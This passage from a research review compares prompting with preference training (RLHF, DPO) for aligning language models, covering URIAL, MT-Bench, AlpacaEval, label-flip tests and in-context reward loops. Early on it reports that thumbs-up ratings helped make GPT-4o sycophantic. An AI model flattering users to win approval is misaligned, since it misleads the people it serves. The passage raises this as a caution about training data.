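The team trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, with no preference labels. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, though it got slightly worse on a set of hard problems. The other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points on AlpacaEval. These results are promising for such cheap data, but they call for caution because a user's next message shows whether an answer pleased them, and a pleasing answer may not have served them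 well. Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness, and they helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Distillation can also teach a model to use a prompt that stays in place. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), the model keeps a set of guesses about the user in its prompt. The teacher sees the same guesses plus the user's next message, and the student learns to give the answer the teacher would give with this hindsight. The guesses remain in text, where they are easy to revise, while training updates the weights so that the model gets better at acting on them.

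Reward models can learn from written comments too. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) puts an expert grader's comments in the prompt of a cheaper reward model, then trains that model to reach similar judgments without them. This closed about 80% of the performance gap, whether the prompt contained only the comments or also included the expert's scores and full reasoning. If comments from human experts work equally well, the experts may not need to give numerical scores.

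### Prompting for a reward, then training on it

The prompt and the weights can also belong to different models. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses human rankings to guide a language model that writes a reward function, a short program that scores a simulated robot's movements. The method, In-Context Preference Learning, works in rounds.

1. The language model reads a description of the task and writes six reward functions.
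2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate agent on each one.
3. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst.
4. The two matching reward functions go back into the language model's prompt, along with records of how training went, and it writes six more.

Five rounds take 49 comparisons, including a final choice among the winners. Conventional methods learn a reward model from comparisons without prior knowledge of the task. The table shows scores on two tasks, making a four-legged robot run and making a humanoid run, with a program in place of the person. Each score is the best of five repetitions.

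| Method | Comparisons | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional method | 49 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Best conventional method | 15,000 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4's reward functions without feedback | none | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| In-Context Preference Learning | 49 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

Without any feedback, GPT-4 outperformed training on 15,000 comparisons on both tasks, so most of the advantage comes from its knowledge of how to write reward functions. The preferences added a smaller improvement. Removing the worst reward function and the training records from the prompt made little consistent difference on the nine tasks in the study, which suggests that most of this improvement came from seeing what people liked.

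With real people as judges, the average gain over GPT-4 without feedback was 18% across five tasks, compared with 27% for the simulated judge. On two of the five tasks, the gain with real people was only about 1%. Yu and colleagues also tried to make the humanoid jump like a person, a goal that is hard to put into a formula. The early agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After several rounds of feedback, they bent both legs and lowered their upper bodies before jumping. Most of the 20 volunteers preferred this version to the one without feedback.

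## Benchmark comparisons of prompting and training

Most comparisons of prompting and training use instruction-following tests judged by a language model. The two best-known tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, measure human preference only indirectly, through a model whose judgments often match people's.

### How MT-Bench and AlpacaEval work

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics. The model answers each question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

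AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests with no follow-ups. A judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the length-controlled version estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. In a simplified example, a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds. If its extra length added 0.5 to the log-odds, subtracting that leaves −0.09, a corrected win rate of 48%.

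This correction deals only with length, so a judge may still favour numbered lists, a friendly opening or the style of its own model family. When Krishnan and colleagues checked their main judge, GLM-5.1, on 80 pairs with known labels, it agreed with the label only 60% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset.

MT-Bench also has only 80 questions. If the standard deviation of scores across questions is about 2.5 points, the average has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Questions in several categories have correct answers, so a higher score may reflect better mathematics rather than answers that people like more. Neither benchmark tests whether an answer suits a particular person.

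### Three examples against official tuned models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL, the prompt with three restyled examples, on nine base models. They compared each one with the tuned version from the same developer. These are some of the MT-Bench scores, with URIAL's first in each pair:

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
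|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 vs 7.37 | 6.61 vs 7.03 | 7.11 vs 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 vs 7.31 | 5.86 vs 6.39 | 6.67 vs 6.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 vs 8.96 | 5.09 vs 8.51 | 6.40 vs 8.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 vs 8.27 | 5.31 vs 7.73 | 6.13 vs 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 vs 8.96 | 5.04 vs 9.03 | 6.50 vs 8.99 |

The prompt came close to the tuned model only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used when they introduced URIAL. Across all nine models, the tuned versions scored an average of 0.8 points higher on the first turn and 2.0 points higher on the second.

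Better base models did not close the gap. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the tuned score rose by 1.5 points while the prompted score fell by 0.7. But this test compares a prompt containing three examples with everything a developer does after pretraining, including training on far more data. It shows that a short prompt can't match the whole process, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from human preferences. All nine models also date from 2024 or earlier.

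### The effect of decoding settings

Some of URIAL's success comes from how the program picks each token. Temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a penalty of 1.15, whereas MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by topic and applies no penalty.

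With URIAL's settings but no examples, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn. Adding the URIAL prompt raised the score only to 7.00. The written rules in the prompt made little difference, so most of that gain came from the examples.

The tuned version of Mistral did about equally well with every setting, but the base model did much worse at high temperatures, and even URIAL's score dropped with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. Training probably helps here by making bad tokens rarer. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that would spoil the answer, a 200-token answer avoids them all only 13% of the time, compared with 82% if the share is 0.1%. A temperature of 0 avoids such tokens as long as they are never the most probable choice, so the right settings can replace some of this training for a base model. A study that tests its base model with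 poor settings will overstate what its prompt contributes.

### More examples soon stop helping

URIAL leaves most of a modern context window empty, so Zhao and colleagues tried filling it with examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote by combining randomly chosen skills. About 50 examples fit in Mistral 7B v0.2's context window, and more than 200 fit in Llama 3.1 8B's.

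First-turn scores rose until the prompt had about 20 examples and were flat beyond 30, though Llama's score fell slightly with more than 100 examples. On the second turn, adding examples lowered both models' scores, eventually below those of the base models with no examples.

Choosing examples well worked better than adding more at random. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example after URIAL's three and kept the one with the highest score on MT-Bench. They chose a fifth and a sixth the same way. The fourth example raised Llama's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it only to 7.81. Mistral's score rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with the fourth example and then fell to 7.43. For both models, one chosen example matched the best result from random ones.

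This search used the benchmark's own questions, so some of the gain may be luck. If the scores of 100 equally good prompts varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would score about 0.25 above average by chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested the chosen prompts on AlpacaEval. Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 7.3% to 8.6% with the fourth example. Mistral's fell from 8.2% to 7.5%, and reached 8.6% only with all three additions. The chosen examples seem to help a little beyond MT-Bench, but much less reliably.

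All of these examples show good answers without preference labels. Krishnan and colleagues found a similar plateau with labeled pairs, which their system turns into written rules. With 10 to 50 pairs, the resulting prompts beat DPO in 58% to 65% of comparisons on average, with no upward trend as the number of pairs grew. This may reflect the limits of a page of rules more than those of long prompts, because the answering model never saw the pairs.

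### The same examples in the prompt and in training

In the fairest comparison in their study, Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same data. They either put SkillMix examples in a base model's prompt or used an equal number for instruction tuning, then compared the MT-Bench scores.

On the first turn, prompting and training did about equally well with Mistral up to 50 examples, after which the results from training kept improving. With Llama, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. A developer with only a few dozen good examples can therefore prompt the model instead of training it without getting worse results on single questions.

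Prompting and training nearly tie when there are very few examples, perhaps because both mostly bring out what the base model could already do. Mistral scored about 6.5 with no examples, and training on three examples consisted of about a dozen small updates.

The result reversed on the second turn. Training on more examples raised the score, in Mistral's case almost to that of the official tuned model, while adding examples to the prompt lowered it. Yet none of the examples, in training or in the prompt, had a second turn. Zhao and colleagues conclude that prompting overfits to the style of the examples. A more specific explanation is that each question in such a prompt starts a new topic, so the model may treat a follow-up as another unrelated question. A trained model answers without those unrelated questions in its prompt.

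The best prompts with two-turn examples closed about half of the gap to the tuned models on follow-up questions. Adding a follow-up question and answer written by GPT-4o to each of URIAL's three examples raised Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping URIAL's examples unchanged and adding three two-turn SkillMix examples under a separate heading instead raised the score to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the official tuned model. The same prompt raised Mistral's score from 5.55 to 6.31, compared with 7.21 for its tuned version. Adding six two-turn examples instead of three brought no further benefit.

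### Why classification keeps improving

Results are very different for sorting short texts into categories. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested five such tasks, including assigning bank customers' questions to 77 types of problem. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token context by an average of 36.8 percentage points. Performance kept rising past 2,000 examples.

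Classification examples give a model more new information than preference labels do. Ten examples can show at most ten of a bank's 77 categories, and general knowledge can't tell a model exactly how the bank separates them. A label chosen from 150 categories can carry about 7 bits of information, while a preference label can carry at most 1 bit, or about 0.4 if it's as noisy as the labels from InstructGPT's labelers. Classification examples are also short, at about 25 tokens each. Two thousand of them fit in about 50,000 tokens, which would hold only about 70 preference pairs of 700 tokens each.

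The model also seems to use these examples mostly by looking up ones similar to the new question. Bertsch and colleagues stopped distant examples from attending to one another, while letting the new question attend to all of them, and accuracy hardly changed. A preference prompt could work the same way if it held a comparison close to the user's question, but applying a general preference to an unfamiliar question is harder.

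With longer prompts, performance also depended less on the choice and order of examples. On the banking task, retrieving the most relevant examples beat choosing them at random by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. Reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reordering 10. But grouping the examples by category still cut accuracy by 25.7 points on a task with about 150 categories.

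Prompting usually beat LoRA when both used the same small set of examples. On the task with the most categories, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning ever beat prompting with an equal number of examples. On most tasks, however, full fine-tuning on many more examples than fit in the prompt gave the best results.

Two results limit how far this supports long prompts for today's assistants. On the task with about 150 categories, the large models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off quickly, and some of their early gain came from learning the category names. On the one writing task, summarizing chats, scores kept rising up to at least 250 examples. This shows that writing scores do not always level off early, but the scores measured similarity to a reference summary, not which summary people preferred.

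### Judged quality and checkable instructions

*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* compares URIAL-style prompts with several kinds of training on Llama 2. GPT-4o scored the answers to 200 requests on qualities such as clarity and safety. The prompted 70-billion-parameter base model scored higher than the official chat model, which was trained with RLHF, but the chat model scored higher at the two smaller sizes.

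The results for the largest model look different on four other tests. LIMA is the set of 1,000 examples that Zhou, Liu and colleagues collected, and Alpaca is a set of about 56,000 answers from GPT-4. "Base" means the base model with only the question:

| Test | Base | URIAL | Trained on LIMA | Trained on Alpaca | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 42.2% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 29.4% |
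| Using tools | – | 46.9 | 17.6 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| MT-Bench | 3.46 | 5.34 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 6.31 |
| Checkable instructions | 30.9% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 43.5% | 45.5% |

On factual questions, *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* argues that both training and prompting weaken access to the base model's knowledge, but that prompting does less harm. This is hard to tell from the scores, because an answer counts only if the correct fact appears in its first sentence. A model that starts with a pleasantry can lose the point even if it gives the correct fact in the next sentence. Prompting's lead on tool use comes from only 100 test cases, though the prompted 13-billion-parameter model also beat its chat version (45.5 against 39.8).

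Writing style doesn't affect the scores in the last row, IF-Eval, because the test's 541 requests have conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The prompt barely helped the largest model and made the two smaller ones worse. Even the chat model with 7 billion weights, at 41.5%, scored higher than the prompted model with 70 billion. Training on LIMA's 1,000 examples didn't help either, but training on Alpaca did. Alpaca has no preference labels, so a good part of the chat model's advantage on this test may come from the amount of instruction data rather than from RLHF.

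The MT-Bench row also shows how much scores depend on the set-up. Zhao and colleagues report 7.11 for Llama 2 70B with URIAL and 7.20 for its tuned version. In this row, the same pair scores 5.34 and 6.31. Model compression, decoding settings or a different judge could explain the difference, so it is safer to compare scores within a study than between studies.

### A learned prompt against reinforcement learning

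Longer optimization can produce a better prompt than a few example answers can. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* makes the boldest claim for such prompts, which is that a library of written lessons beats reinforcement learning at a tiny fraction of the cost. The tests are AIME mathematics problems, so they provide no direct evidence about human preference. All the models in this table could run code:

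| Model | Method | Cost of learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | – | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Written lessons | $4 | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | – | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (ReTool) | $10,000 | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (AFM) | $10,000 | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | None | – | 80.0% | 67.9% |
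| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Written lessons | $18 | 82.7% | 73.3% |

DeepSeek with lessons beats the trained models, but it has 671 billion weights and already beat them without lessons. It led ReTool on AIME 2024 by 13 points without lessons and by 15.7 points with them.

Comparing models of the same size shows more clearly what each method adds. Lessons raised Qwen3-32B by 4.4 points on AIME 2024, while training raised Qwen2.5-32B by about 37 from a similar starting score. The models still differ, and Qwen3 ran with its extended reasoning switched off. The training runs also used thousands of problems, while the lessons used 100. Even so, the gap is too large to support the idea that written lessons can generally replace training on this kind of task.

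The cost argument is stronger. For someone who can't afford to train, the best option may be to rent a stronger model and improve its prompt. The cost advantage shrinks with heavy use, because each problem costs about $0.02 with DeepSeek and its lessons, compared with $0.005 with ReTool on a busy server. At those prices, ReTool's training pays for itself after roughly 665,000 problems.

Lessons in the prompt are also easy to swap when the subject changes. DeepSeek used one library of lessons for mathematics and another for web search, where its score rose from 63.2% to 67.8%. After training on mathematics, ReTool scored 18.3% on a web search test, down from 31.9% for the untrained model. But training on one subject doesn't always harm performance on another. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for web search scored 43.5% on AIME 2024, above the 29.1% in the table.

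GEPA's win over reinforcement learning is more convincing because both methods used the same model, Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues gave the training run 24,000 attempts, and GEPA beat it by up to 20% on individual tasks. They note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a longer run might have changed the result. These tasks also mostly have checkable answers.

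### The same preferences in the prompt and in training

To find out whether a prompt can replace RLHF, researchers would need to put the same labeled pairs in a current model's prompt and in a DPO or RLHF run. The people who supplied the labels could then compare the prompted and trained models' answers to new questions. Few published experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to come close to this, and the closest use small or older models, with language models in place of people.

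In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with several kinds of training, using the same users' choices for each. They built two questionnaires. One has 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions, and ten characters who choose among them. The other has 100 general questions, each with four answers, and eight users who differ in the expertise, detail and tone they prefer. GPT-4o wrote the options and made every choice. About half of each user's choices served as examples, 64 for the game and 50 for the general questions.

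Llama 3.2 3B then had to write answers for each user to unfamiliar questions. A language model judged how often they beat the same model's answers without personalization:

| Method | Game characters | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers in the prompt | 73.6% | 66.3% |
| The same, describing the user first | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 69.7% | 68.3% |
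| DPO | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| RLHF | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| *FaST*'s best training method on average | 82.1% | 73.4% |

The first and third rows use the same data, and their averages are close, at 70.0% and 69.0%. Describing the user first raises the prompt's average to 74.8%, compared with 75.3% for DPO, though DPO does clearly better on the general questions. DPO also had the advantage of using the rejected answers, which were not in the prompt. RLHF's poor result is weak evidence of how it usually performs, because 50 or 64 choices are very few for training a reward model.

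Predicting which option a user would choose gave the opposite result. With the user's earlier choices in its prompt, Llama was right 40.9% of the time for the game characters and 26.8% for the general questions, where guessing would score 33.3% and 25%. A reward model trained on the same choices reached 62.6% and 70.9%. Even when the prompt already contained the question and the user's choice, Llama picked the right option only 52.5% and 41.9% of the time. Thonet and colleagues blame the task's format, which required replying with an option's number. A stronger model might do much better, so this result doesn't establish a general limit on prompts.

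*FaST* introduces a predictor that doesn't require training a language model. GPT-4o lists 20 features of the answers, such as humour, a small model scores every answer on each feature, and a program learns a weight for how much each feature matters to the user. With Phi-4-mini as the small model, the predictor got 69.4% and 75.3% of choices right. Learning the weights for all eight users of the general questionnaire took about seven seconds on a CPU, compared with 50 minutes on a GPU for the reward models. *FaST* then uses the predictions to train the model that writes the answers.

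Krishnan and colleagues also drew their prompts and their DPO training data from the same datasets, but used 20 pairs for the prompt and about 1,000 for DPO. When they picked the best rule-writing model for each dataset afterwards, the prompt beat DPO in 75% of comparisons on average. That lead looks doubtful because the two methods did about equally well against Qwen 2.5 32B, the model both started from. The prompt won 70% of those comparisons and DPO won 71%.

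Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates against the original model imply how the two methods should do against each other:

| Dataset | Prompt beats original | DPO beats original | Implied: prompt beats DPO | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 66% | 71% | 44% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 49% | 75% |
| General helpfulness | 55% | 70% | 34% | 58% |

The figures could be consistent if the prompted answers were slightly better than DPO's on most questions and both lost to the original model on the same remaining ones. The judge's inconsistency is another possible cause. On 13% to 25% of questions, depending on the dataset, its verdicts went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Coin flips would produce a circle 25% of the time, and the judge did no better than that on general helpfulness.

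The general helpfulness dataset is the closest to the original purpose of RLHF, and on it DPO clearly improved on the original model while the prompt barely did. The Gemma judge gave the prompt a 29% win rate against DPO, close to the implied 34%. With 50 pairs instead of 20, the prompt's win rate was still only 30%. Krishnan and colleagues recommend prompts of this kind for narrow subjects, and they recommend preference training when thousands of labels are available.

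## Do models learn from the labels or only copy the examples?

A benchmark score can't explain why a prompt full of preference pairs improved a model's answers. The model may have worked out from the labels what the user likes, or it may just have picked up the topic, format and style of the example answers, which it could do without labels. Researchers tell these apart with the label-flip test, in which they swap the preferred and rejected labels, or the high and low rewards, keep the rest of the prompt the same and check whether the output changes.

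### How a learner should react

Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer short or long answers, and each label matches the user's taste 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labelers. Each label in favour of a short answer multiplies the odds that the user likes short answers by 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. Four such labels bring the odds to about 760 to 1. Reversing all four gives the same odds in favour of long answers, so a model that makes the same prediction in both cases isn't using the labels.

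A model with good reason to expect one answer may be right to keep predicting it after seeing a label for the other. If 95% of people like short answers, the odds favouring "short" start at 19 to 1, and one label in favour of a long answer lowers them only to 3.6 to 1. The model should still predict "short", but with a probability of 78% instead of 95%. A good test therefore measures the model's probabilities, or makes sure that the reversed labels imply a different choice.

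### Reward models that overlook the labels

Wang and colleagues, who developed P-TTT, took the second precaution. They gave prompted reward models four of a simulated user's past comparisons and had them score two new answers. They then swapped the labels in some of the four pairs. They kept a case only if the model had been right with the original labels and every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other new answer. After the swap, the prompted models still scored the same answer higher in 85.95% of cases on average, compared with about 22% for P-TTT, which writes the labels into fast weights.

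On the dataset with two types of user, adding pairs to the prompt raised the Llama model's accuracy on its training examples from 49.55% to 99.81%, but the model did little better than guessing on new questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

A model can easily find such a shortcut in this set-up. The four pairs come from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, and there are only 7,516 training examples, so nearly every example has its own combination. A model can memorize which answer goes with each combination without reading the labels, but this doesn't help with a new question.

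The poor accuracy on new questions and the tiny size of the two models also limit what we can conclude from the 85.95% figure. A model that barely beats guessing gets most of its correct predictions by luck, so reversing the labels is unlikely to change them. The test helps explain why these models failed to personalize, but it doesn't show that a model could predict preferences well while ignoring labels.

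Telling the model to use the labels didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the smaller model with an instruction that explained both labels and told it to favour answers like the chosen ones. With two types of user, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.83% to 8.98%, but with four types it fell from 20.82% to 8.17%.

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* reports that off-the-shelf models also struggle to infer preferences from past feedback. In its synthetic test, any candidate answer can be the best, depending on the user. The result in *APeB* (2026) is more encouraging, since a user's own history helped three models substantially while a stranger's helped them little. But a stranger's history differs in topics as well as preferences, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

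### False rewards and copied failures

Kwon and colleagues ran label-flip tests on loops that put earlier attempts and their rewards back into the prompt. Their abstract refers to four benchmarks, but the paper describes only three. Two consist of programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, and the third is the science game ScienceWorld. All three have checkable results, so they provide only indirect evidence about human preference.

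In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task repeatedly, with true, reversed, random or missing rewards. All four versions scored higher than independent attempts on every benchmark. Random and missing rewards worked about as well as true ones, and reversed rewards worked slightly worse on the programming problems. But with 40 tasks per benchmark, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate effect. On one programming test, the score was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with missing ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0.

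A second experiment gave six models the same five attempts at each programming problem and changed only the rewards. Of the 360 task-model pairs, 213 did no better with the attempts than without them. Another 133 improved, but random or reversed rewards worked at least as well as true ones. Only 14 were sensitive to reward, meaning that true rewards worked better than both random and reversed ones.

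The count of 14 probably understates the models' sensitivity to rewards. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still give the best score in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49. Only 14 did, which suggests that many scores tied, perhaps because the model solved the problem whatever rewards it saw. In the main experiment, where attempts built up over time, reward-sensitive cases made up half of the improvement on one of the programming tests.

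Kwon and colleagues also measured copying by putting ten attempts in the prompt and checking how much the presence of one attempt raised the model's probability of writing it again. When the prompt showed no rewards, adding the worst attempt raised its average log-probability per token by 0.416. When the prompt gave that attempt a falsely high reward, the increase was 0.474. The difference is 0.058, so they put the effect of the reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. With the attempt's true, low reward, however, the increase was 0.360. The difference between the false and true rewards is therefore 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt without rewards.

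The team also counted how often newly written programs matched the worst or the best attempt:

| What the prompt contained | Matched the worst | Matched the best |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with that attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

An appendix gives 3.6% and 2.4% for the last row, which makes the effect on the best attempt smaller. With either set of figures, the rewards shift the model's output in the right direction. But the model still wrote the worst attempt more than three times as often when the prompt showed that attempt with a low reward as when it showed only the problem.

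Marking all ten attempts as failures reduced copying only slightly, with the share of new programs that matched any of the ten falling from 30.5% to about 27%. The share was 16.3% when the model saw only the problem. Telling the model to avoid repeating failures and try a different direction left the share at about 30%. Including rejected answers in a preference prompt may therefore encourage some of the behaviour the prompt is meant to prevent.

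Two other changes worked better. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what went wrong cut the share of matches to about 12%. Letting the model write a short thought before answering lowered matches with the worst attempt from 2.5% to 1.3% and raised matches with the best from 3.0% to 5.7%. This suggests the model can use the rewards but doesn't do so reliably when it answers straight away.

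### Scrambled attempts and mismatched answers

Kwon and colleagues found that damaged attempts worked about as well as intact ones. With ten attempts from an earlier run in the prompt, the programs passed an average of 24.5% of their tests. The average was 24.3% when they shuffled the lines of each attempt, 25.1% when they alternated lines from two attempts, and 24.2% when they inserted a stray token that stopped the code from running. It was only 12.2% when the prompt contained attempts at a different problem.

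They conclude that the model relies on the form of the attempts, not their meaning. I think this goes too far, because a shuffled program still contains nearly all its lines, and a model that can write such programs may be able to put the lines back in order. In ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task worked about as well as the model's own history, so programming was the only area where relevance clearly mattered.

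Scrambling does much more harm when the examples are answers to open questions. Zhao and colleagues mixed up the questions and answers in prompts for two base models, using URIAL's three examples and the three chosen by their search. These are the first-turn MT-Bench scores:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 7.43 | 7.81 |
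| Answers only | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Questions only | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 1.50 | 4.36 |

All three kinds of mismatch made both models perform worse than they did with no examples, though the most harmful kind differed between the models. Answers without questions gave about half the full benefit, presumably by showing the right style.

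The results show that the content of the examples matters, but a model that only imitates them could produce the same results. When every answer in a prompt is unrelated to its question, a model that continues the pattern will give the user an unrelated answer too. The test can't show whether models use preference labels, because the examples had none.

### Evidence that models use rewards

Song and colleagues, whose loop did well on the Game of 24, tested versions of it with parts removed or changed. Performance dropped when they set every reward to 0 and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Asking for a different answer each time, without rewards, also did significantly worse than the full loop, so variety alone doesn't explain its success. But setting every reward to 0 marks every attempt as a failure, which may discourage the model from building on good ones, so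 that test differs from removing the rewards.

They also looked for signs of the rewards inside Qwen3-32B during creative writing. They gave each of 500 attempts a random reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much each of 2,048 attention heads attended to each attempt. For 597 heads, attention correlated with the reward at the 5% significance level, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among those 597 heads, 249 attended more to high-reward attempts and 348 attended more to low-reward ones.

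This is good evidence that the model registers the rewards, which Kwon and colleagues also accept, but weak evidence that it learns from them. With 500 observations, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to be statistically significant, even though the reward then explains less than 1% of the variation in a head's attention. A head that attends to bad attempts could also help the model copy them.

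The results of the test on unseen abstracts are harder to explain unless the model learned from the rewards, which were its only information about the missing wording. But Song and colleagues don't describe running that test with false rewards.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, did try false rewards, on classification tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had to assign requests to categories without seeing a list of them. After each guess, it received feedback in words, such as "Good job!" for a correct one. For every new request, the program put a random tenth of the past guesses in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on 77 types of banking question and 150 types of general request, after up to 10,000 guesses:

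| Past guesses in the prompt | Banking | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Right guesses only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Right and wrong, with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Right and wrong, without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Right and wrong, with reversed feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Wrong guesses only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

The model clearly used the feedback, but it also benefited from seeing the requests and its own guesses. With reversed feedback, it still achieved 38% of the gain from true feedback on banking questions and 60% on general requests. The gains without true feedback therefore seem too large to call negligible, as Monea and colleagues do.

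The best results came from leaving out wrong guesses. The program does the filtering, so the model only needs to imitate what remains. This is useful for developers, but it amounts to showing the model the preferred answers and discarding the rejected ones. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly, which fits the improvement Kwon and colleagues saw when their model wrote down a thought first.

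### Why the results differ

Model size alone can't explain the conflict, because both of these teams tested Llama 3.1 8B. In Kwon's study, stronger models didn't respond more to rewards. GPT-5 mini improved on 39 of 60 programming problems and the smallest Qwen model on 10, but each was sensitive to the reward on only two.

Instructions don't seem to explain much, since Kwon and colleagues report that rewards had little effect even with instructions like Song's to explore or to aim for higher rewards. Whether the rewards are numbers or words may matter more. In ScienceWorld, reversing numerical rewards made no clear difference, but reversing rewards written as words, from "failure" to "success", lowered performance. Monea's feedback was also in words.

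The two teams also scored their loops differently. The main tests by Song and colleagues count the best attempt so far, while those by Kwon's team average the scores of the current attempts. A model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% by either method. A model with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt averages 30%, but after five attempts it has solved about 83% of the problems (1 − 0.7⁵). A change that makes attempts more varied can therefore raise the best-so-far score without raising the average.

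The choice of task probably matters most for human preferences. A model can often tell for itself whether a program is correct, so a true reward adds little and the model can ignore a false one. It can't check its answers this way when the reward is its only clue. When Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless labels, models without feedback didn't improve. With only the right guesses kept, Llama's accuracy on 150 categories rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. Learning a person's taste is more like this second kind of task, because a model can't tell from two good answers which one the person prefers. Kwon's results may therefore understate how much a model could learn from preference labels, although Wang's small models failed to learn from them even when they needed to.

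Models can improve from false rewards in training as well as in prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards are random. After two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same answers and random rewards, one had improved more on average than the other. Some of the improvement from training may therefore also come from what the model could already do.

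### Larger models and the random-label debate

The argument about labels began with classification. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that randomly labeling the examples in a prompt barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models use examples mainly to recognize the task and its format. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that the effect of changing the labels depends on the model. Its experiments reversed the labels of 16 examples per category, for instance by marking positive texts as negative, and scored the predictions against the true labels. A model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would score 0%.

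With reversed labels, the accuracy of GPT-3 models never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version stayed at or above 50%. Instruction tuning made the model better at learning meaningless labels but less likely to follow labels that contradicted what it had already learned. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored some of the ability to follow reversed labels by training models on examples with arbitrary labels. Few-shot preference optimization similarly trains a model on users who disagree.

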